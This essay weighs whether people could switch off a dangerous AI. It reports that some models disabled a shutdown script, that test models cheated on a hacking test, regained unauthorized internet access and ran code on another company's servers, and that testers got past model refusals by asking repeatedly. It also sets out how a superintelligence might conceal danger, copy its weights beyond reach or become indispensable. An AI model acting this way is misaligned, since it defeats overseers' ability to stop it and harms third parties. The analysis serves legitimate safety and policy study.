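The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by an AI that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. Interfering with a shutdown instruction or hiding a capability from a monitoring system also counts, so an order would not always have to wait for deaths. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

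The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this could leave out a powerful model in its first year on sale, although the department would update the definitions by rule. Incidents during structured testing do not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach, which helped bring the bill attention, began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

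At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

Even if the bill passes, it would reach only copies that a covered company controls. It sensibly counts an AI's unauthorized access to its own weights as a loss of control, but the remedy is an order to the company. If the AI or a thief had already sent the weights to a server elsewhere, the company could obey the order and the other copy would keep running. Lieu acknowledged a related gap in August, when he said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He called them "a difficult problem", because once a company has put a model on the internet, people take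 it and change it however they want.

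## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

The two sides agree on more than the podcasts suggest. People can switch off a model that runs only on machines they can find and get into, but they may not be able to if copies have spread to machines that nobody has listed. Yampolskiy limited his claim to superintelligence even in the answer that contained his Bitcoin dare. Those who say we could unplug a dangerous AI can admit, without weakening their case much, that a stray copy on an unknown server is hard to reach.

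*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines how AI catastrophes might unfold and where people could interrupt them. It gives three conditions for a shutdown to work. People have to detect the danger in time, it has to be on machines they can reach, and stopping it must not create a greater hazard. The two sides disagree mostly about whether these conditions would hold, and there is at least some evidence on each condition. The rest of the disagreement is about whether a superintelligence could stop people from meeting them.

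### Where a dangerous model could run

The most capable models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model over the internet. So for a while after training, a new frontier model exists in only a few places. How long this lasts depends partly on how soon someone publishes an open-weight model that can do the same things.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks and several long simulated attacks on computer networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On the short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from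 four months earlier. On the long attacks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months.

Other measurements also put the delay at several months, but they don't show it steadily shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking in October 2026. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as slightly wider than in October 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match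 the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting platforms can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies. The developer can't make them install a fix either. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, some of which are already weak. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times.

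How much these figures support the no-plug reply depends on why a model is dangerous. If any model of that ability would be dangerous, people can rely on unplugging it for perhaps four to seven months, until someone releases an open-weight equivalent. But a model might instead be dangerous because of a goal it happened to acquire in training. An open-weight model of equal ability might not share that goal, so people would mainly need to keep the dangerous model's weights from getting out. Most stories about rogue AI are of this kind, and the delay between closed and open models matters little in them.

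Hardware is also still an obstacle for individuals. The largest open-weight model in July 2026 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). By the same memory calculation, at one byte per parameter, one copy needs two eight-chip servers, which cost more than $800,000. Many companies and universities could afford that, but very few individuals could.

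Smaller models do reach home computers, with a longer delay. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the delay in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Ahmad Osman (2026) forecast that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would run on one such chip in roughly 18 months. His company works on AI that people run on their own machines, and he may well be optimistic. On his forecast, home computers would match GLM-5.2 around the end of 2027, about two years after the closed models that AISI compared it with.

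So the newest models still run in places where people could switch them off, but models of similar ability will probably be impossible to recall within a year. It is much less certain whether a rogue AI could move out of a data centre by itself. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model some money and a copy of its own weights, then seeing whether it could find hardware, install itself and keep running for several weeks while a team of people tried to find it. If capable models kept failing, the data-centre argument would be much stronger than it looks from the figures on open weights.

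### Whether anyone would notice in time

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best evidence so far on whether people would notice. On June 27, on-call staff looked into an alert about the activity of the OpenAI models under test and decided there was no reason to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The models had regained unauthorized internet access by July 8, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

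Both sides can cite this incident. OpenAI had a working switch, and used it to stop the runs and quarantine the weights of the model mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported that the day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, it had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment. But OpenAI used the switch eleven days after the models got back online, and by then they had spent several days inside another company's systems. Stopping them didn't take back the data they had already copied.

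The delay is more worrying because people had noticed warning signs. Besides the alert in June, an internal team had seen unauthorized internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its importance. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Sienicki and Sienicki break an intervention into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. OpenAI detected the problem early but was slow to understand it.

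Hugging Face seems to have moved faster once it detected the attack, although it did not know whose models were responsible. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. So open-weight models, which nobody can recall, are also of some use in defence.

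One incident can't support a confident generalization. The models were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so odd behaviour on the network may have looked more normal to the staff than it would have elsewhere. OpenAI says the models were mostly trying to cheat on the test, and doesn't describe them as trying to avoid being switched off. An AI determined to go unnoticed would presumably have been harder to catch. But Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

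People don't always have to understand a problem before they act on it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automatic limits can stop a system on a warning sign, and OpenAI says it is using much more computing power to monitor its models' written reasoning so that it can intervene sooner. Companies could show whether this works by publishing the time between the first warning and the shutdown for every incident. They could also run drills without warning the on-call staff. If the usual delay fell from weeks to minutes, the claim that we could unplug a dangerous AI would be much more convincing, at least for models that are not good at hiding.

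### Who would pull the plug, and at what cost

OpenAI's decision in July was easier because the model mainly responsible for the incident was for internal research and had no customers. The company says the incident did not affect its products. It did accept some disruption, since it then delayed some of its largest training runs. Turning off a model that hospitals, banks and government offices use every day would be harder.

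Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organization can keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, yet find it increasingly hard to do so because it has nothing to replace the system with. This is plausible, but they argue it in general terms and give no measurements.

Accidental outages provide a little evidence. In June 2025, an update to OpenAI's servers went wrong and caused errors for many ChatGPT users for much of a day. That November, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of websites, made ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude unreachable for many users for a few hours. These outages were a nuisance for most people, but they were short, and companies have given AI a lot more work since then. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the interruption was longer, but customers could use its other models or those of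 its competitors. None of these cases shows what would happen if a government had to turn off every leading model at once, or keep one off for a year.

Better evidence would not be hard to get. A hospital or a bank could switch off its AI systems for a planned day and record what stopped working, how long staff took to do the work by other means, and which jobs nobody remembered how to do. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backup systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for changing over. All of these would make a real shutdown less disruptive, so an organization that held such drills would also reduce its dependence on AI. Even severe disruption might not prevent a shutdown, since Iran's government kept its country offline for almost three months.

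Bostrom's critic on LessWrong objected in 2015 that containing one superintelligence does not stop other people from releasing another. The same objection applies to switching an AI off. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the US government could order a company to shut down the most capable model in the world if that model had caused a serious enough incident. Competitors would still have models nearly as good, and on the figures above, an open-weight equivalent might be four to seven months away. OpenAI expects that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those of the models behind the July incident.

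Shutting down one model would therefore mostly give people more time, which can be very useful. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models. But the value of that time depends on how people use it and whether they can get other developers to stop too. MIRI's draft treaty is one attempt to get them to stop, but no government has adopted it.

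The objection makes the unplug claim less reassuring, because many people who find it comforting are usually talking about AI in general, and the switch turns off only one system at a time. The objection doesn't show that people would fail to switch off any particular AI.

### Whether a superintelligence could prevent its own shutdown

The internet and Bitcoin don't plan anything, so comparing a superintelligence to them provides no evidence for Yampolskiy's claim that it would outwit the people trying to turn it off.

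Bostrom supported this claim by pointing out that chimpanzees never managed to switch off humanity. The sceptic has a good answer. Chimpanzees never supplied humans with food, and humans could get along without them. An AI needs chips and electricity, which people make, own and deliver, and intelligence alone does not supply either. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar but more general point. Superhuman performance on mental tasks does not by itself make a system dangerous, because what it can accomplish also depends on computing power, money, tools and other people's help. On this view, a superintelligence housed in a single building would stop running when somebody cut the power, even though it understood its situation perfectly.

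The usual response is that an intelligent system can obtain what it lacks. The July incident gives this some support. According to Axios, models well short of superintelligence ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Running copies of themselves there would have been much harder, because it would have taken AI chips with enough memory to hold the weights. But the incident does show that an AI can use computers it doesn't own. It could also pay for hardware or persuade someone to provide it. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, a system's access to resources can grow after its operators deploy it, so the limits they set at deployment may not hold later.

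An AI might not need to do anything underhand to stay running. As long as it is useful, people will gladly supply it with electricity and build more data centres for it. The sceptic is right that the AI would depend on people, but by then people might depend on it just as much, and it is not obvious which side could last longer without the other.

Researchers have also tested whether models would try to avoid a shutdown. In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave several models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut down the computer partway through. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, disabled the script and kept working. This fits the old story about the robot and the coffee reasonably well, since the shutdown would have kept the models from finishing a task. The experiment is very little evidence about whether a model could succeed against people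 who were determined to shut it down, because the researchers could have stopped it at any time.

Nobody can test a superintelligence before one exists, and by then it may be too late to learn from the result. But researchers can hold shutdown exercises in which teams of people, helped by weaker models, try to find and stop a stronger one. The exercises could show whether the teams do worse as the gap in ability grows. The sceptic's answer would look better if people who controlled the power supply kept winning by a wide margin, while a steady fall in their success rate would be a reason to take Yampolskiy's prediction seriously. Either way, researchers would still have to judge whether the results apply to an AI far beyond human ability.

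A superintelligence might have an easier job than the people trying to shut it down, because they need all three conditions to hold and it would only have to defeat one. It could conceal the danger until late, copy itself onto machines out of people's reach, or make itself so useful that turning it off would do more harm than leaving it on. Much of this work might already be done for it. OpenAI's staff overlooked the warnings in July without any known effort by the models to mislead them, developers choose to publish capable models, and businesses come to depend on AI because it saves them money.
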